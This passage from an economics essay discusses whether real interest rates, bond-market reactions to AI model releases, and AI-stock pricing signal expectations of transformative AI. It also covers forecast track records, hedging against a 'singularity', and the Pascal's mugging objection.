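Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers have to pay them more. The rate also rises by about 3 percentage points if people think there is a 3 percent chance each year that everyone will die, because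 they discount the future more heavily.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the available information). Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

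Their academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), supports the link between growth and interest rates with data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Rates were also higher when professional forecasters expected faster growth. The periods in the first comparison overlap, so it provides less independent evidence than the number of data points suggests. No country in the data has expected growth of 30 percent, so the forecast for transformative AI extends the pattern far beyond the observed range.

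A more important problem for testing the combined view is that its holder may give explosive growth only a small chance. The table uses the same values of ρ and σ and assumes consumption will grow by either 1 or 30 percent a year for the next ten years.

| Chance of 30% growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 31% |

The interest rate rises slowly at first because a bond is worth most in futures where people need the money. An extra dollar matters little in the explosive future, so a 10 percent chance of that future can lower the bond's price by at most about 10 percent. That adds roughly one percentage point a year to the interest rate on a ten-year bond, and only a third of a point on a thirty-year bond. The same limit applies to extinction, which would make the payment worthless. Low interest rates are therefore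 good evidence that investors don't think transformation is likely, but they don't show whether investors see a 1 percent chance or none.

Many other things also move interest rates by a percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Stephen Miran, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, thought recent fiscal policy, such as higher tariffs, was strongly pushing down the natural rate of interest. Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates the ten-year real rate as mild evidence for transformation because it is high but not clearly outside its historical range. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

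### How bonds respond to new AI models

Studying how rates change around AI news avoids some of these difficulties. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bonds around 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the latest version of the paper, the releases run from ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025.

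Under the Ramsey rule, bond yields should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. Instead, they fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release.

To check that this wasn't chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeatedly picked random dates within each year, as many as there were real releases. Changes as extreme as the real ones were rare when measured over the 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039, after correcting for the many bonds tested). The result was not statistically significant with 30 days on either side (p = 0.132).

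They also sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier or later. Yields fell around the 17 releases that moved the forecast earlier, and the drop was statistically significant in both windows. There was no significant change around the other 13. When they dropped any three releases, the pattern kept its direction, but for some combinations it was no longer statistically significant.

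So investors do seem to respond to AI news, but it is unclear what they conclude from it. In the abstract of an earlier version, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the decline as lower expected growth, a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, or both. The extreme outcomes include both extinction and an economy so rich that money hardly matters. In their simple model, each release would have cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, which comes to about 1.5 points over all 30. It is hard to believe that investors became this much gloomier about growth while learning that AI was improving quickly. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations:

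- The gains from AI may go to owners of risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds might expect to become poorer and save more, even as the economy grows faster.
- Rich households save more of their income. If AI makes them richer, they buy more bonds, which lowers yields.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

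Whether interest rates should rise or fall now depends on the model. Maresca (2025) found that expecting transformative AI could push rates up well before it arrived. In his later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. If both higher and lower rates can be signs of transformation, interest rates have the same defect as Nordhaus's ratio. They become a test again only if a forecaster says beforehand who will gain from AI and who holds the bonds.

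Uncertainty can also keep high growth expectations from showing up in interest rates. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate what five large technology companies must expect for their spending to be worthwhile. That spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026. Their model implies long-run growth of about 7 percent a year on average, but with so much risk that people keep saving as a precaution, so the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The calculation assumes that the companies invest rationally, but they might be overspending, as telecommunications companies did in the late 1990s.

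### Why markets might be wrong or silent

Even investors who expect a transformation may have trouble betting on it. Suppose a fund manager is sure that AI will push interest rates up sharply in 2040. She can bet against long-term bonds now, but if rates fall for three years first, her clients will probably withdraw their money before she is proved right. She can profit before 2040 only if other investors come to agree with her.

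The payoff from betting on transformative AI is also unclear. Someone who bets correctly on extinction can't collect the winnings, and in a world of extreme abundance the winnings may be of little use. Similarly, a couple who expect a 20 percent chance of disaster would be unwise to spend their pension, because they would need it in the other 80 percent of cases.

Growth may also bring benefits that don't reduce the desire to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different things. Chow and colleagues similarly acknowledge that if AI keeps producing valuable new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want money in the future as much as they do now, in which case expected growth wouldn't raise interest rates.

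These objections make low interest rates weaker evidence against transformation, but not evidence for it. A forecaster who dismisses interest rates as evidence when they are low shouldn't cite them when they rise.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts about AI have already missed in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* seem to have expected progress too soon, since in 2025 three of them postponed their median dates for strong AGI. None of those dates has passed, so these are revisions rather than failed predictions.

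The joint essay's forecast that AI might soon beat experts on most benchmarks looks good so far. The forecast included even ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve completely. The best AI score was below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9 percent with added features OpenAI had designed to manage long tasks. But the essay called this outcome only "possible", so the forecast couldn't have been wrong, and readers can't score it as they could if the essay had given a probability.

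An economist who was wrong about benchmarks may still be right about growth. Suppose he gives an AI capability a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and gives fast growth in 2035 a 10 percent chance if it does and a 1 percent chance if it doesn't. His overall probability of fast growth is then 3.7 percent. If the capability does arrive by 2030, that probability should nearly triple, to about 10 percent, but ordinary growth is still much more likely. Raising it further would take evidence about adoption and bottlenecks showing that 10 percent was too low.

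Researchers disagree about how well benchmark scores measure an AI's ability to do useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests don't measure what they appear to, so an AI that solves every problem in SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs, might still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* team agrees there is a gap but thinks it is smaller, and regards some tests, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. An unexpected benchmark result should therefore change forecasts about AI laboratories more than forecasts about hospitals.

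If the superhuman coder that *AI 2027* expects in early 2027 doesn't appear, that will count against fast timelines, but it will provide little evidence about economic growth in 2060.

### Planning for more than the median

Someone who holds both expectations should act differently from someone who holds only the modest one. Planning for the median outcome means ignoring a 15 percent chance of transformation. At that probability, a safety programme is worth paying for if it costs a tenth of the losses it would prevent if transformation happened. An official who accepts the probability but refuses to pay needs another reason, such as a better use for the money.

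*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) works through a case for investors. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and preface, but AI agents produced most of the paper. He warns that one proposition, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as written, but the example below doesn't depend on that proposition.

In the model, there is a 1 percent chance each year of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it. The household's consumption therefore falls by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). AI companies' share of dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent, and their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends grow by only 20 percent.

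AI stocks pay most when the household is poorest, so the household will pay more for them in advance. With no risk of extinction, they cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other stocks. The chance of at least one singularity in ten years is under 10 percent, so an investor who planned only for the median decade would see no reason to pay this premium.

Buying AI stocks is an incomplete hedge because most households can't buy shares in private AI companies. It also costs money in the most likely future, where nothing dramatic happens and the investor has paid too much. Today's high prices for AI stocks don't show that people are hedging, since optimism about profits would also raise them. Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic rise in the share price of the chip maker Nvidia around model releases.

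Chen also considers transfers from AI's owners to everyone else. In a more extreme singularity, output grows tenfold but the household's share falls by 95 percent, so its consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the owners' consumption, with 27 percent of the proceeds wasted, would leave the household with 3.5 times its consumption before the singularity. Governments could write such a rule in advance and apply it only if the singularity came, but they would still need enough power over the owners to collect the tax.

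The same extreme case shows how a small probability can dominate a calculation. When the household's consumption halves, an extra dollar is worth 16 times as much to it as before, and AI dividends would be about 21 times as large. Together, these two factors make the singularity count 341 times as much as an ordinary year in the price of AI stocks. Even at a probability of 0.5 percent a year, the singularity outweighs everything else, and the model gives no finite price for the stocks.

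Critics can take this kind of reasoning to an extreme, in an objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger asks for $1,000 to prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill 10 trillion future people. If the donor gives his story one chance in a billion, the gift saves 10,000 lives on average, more than any ordinary charity could save with the same money. If she lowers the chance to one in a trillion, he can raise his claim to ten thousand trillion lives, which gives the same average. Someone who simply multiplies probability by size therefore seems to have to give money to whoever claims the largest stakes.

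She could resist in several ways, each with a drawback. She could limit how much any outcome can matter, but then she would be nearly indifferent between two disasters of very different sizes. She could ignore all probabilities below one in a million, but ten thousand separate risks of about that size add up to about 1 percent, and she would ignore them all. The most natural reply is that a larger claim needs more evidence, so her probability should fall at least as fast as the stranger's numbers grow. This stops him from winning by inventing bigger numbers, but it doesn't tell her exactly how fast the probability should fall.

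The objection is much weaker against a forecaster who gives transformation a 15 percent chance, or even 1 percent. Households routinely insure against fires that are less likely than that. The objection becomes serious when someone can't defend any particular probability and relies on the size of the outcome to make up for that gap. A large imagined outcome also doesn't show which action would help. If a safety programme is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, its expected benefit is zero however many lives are at stake.
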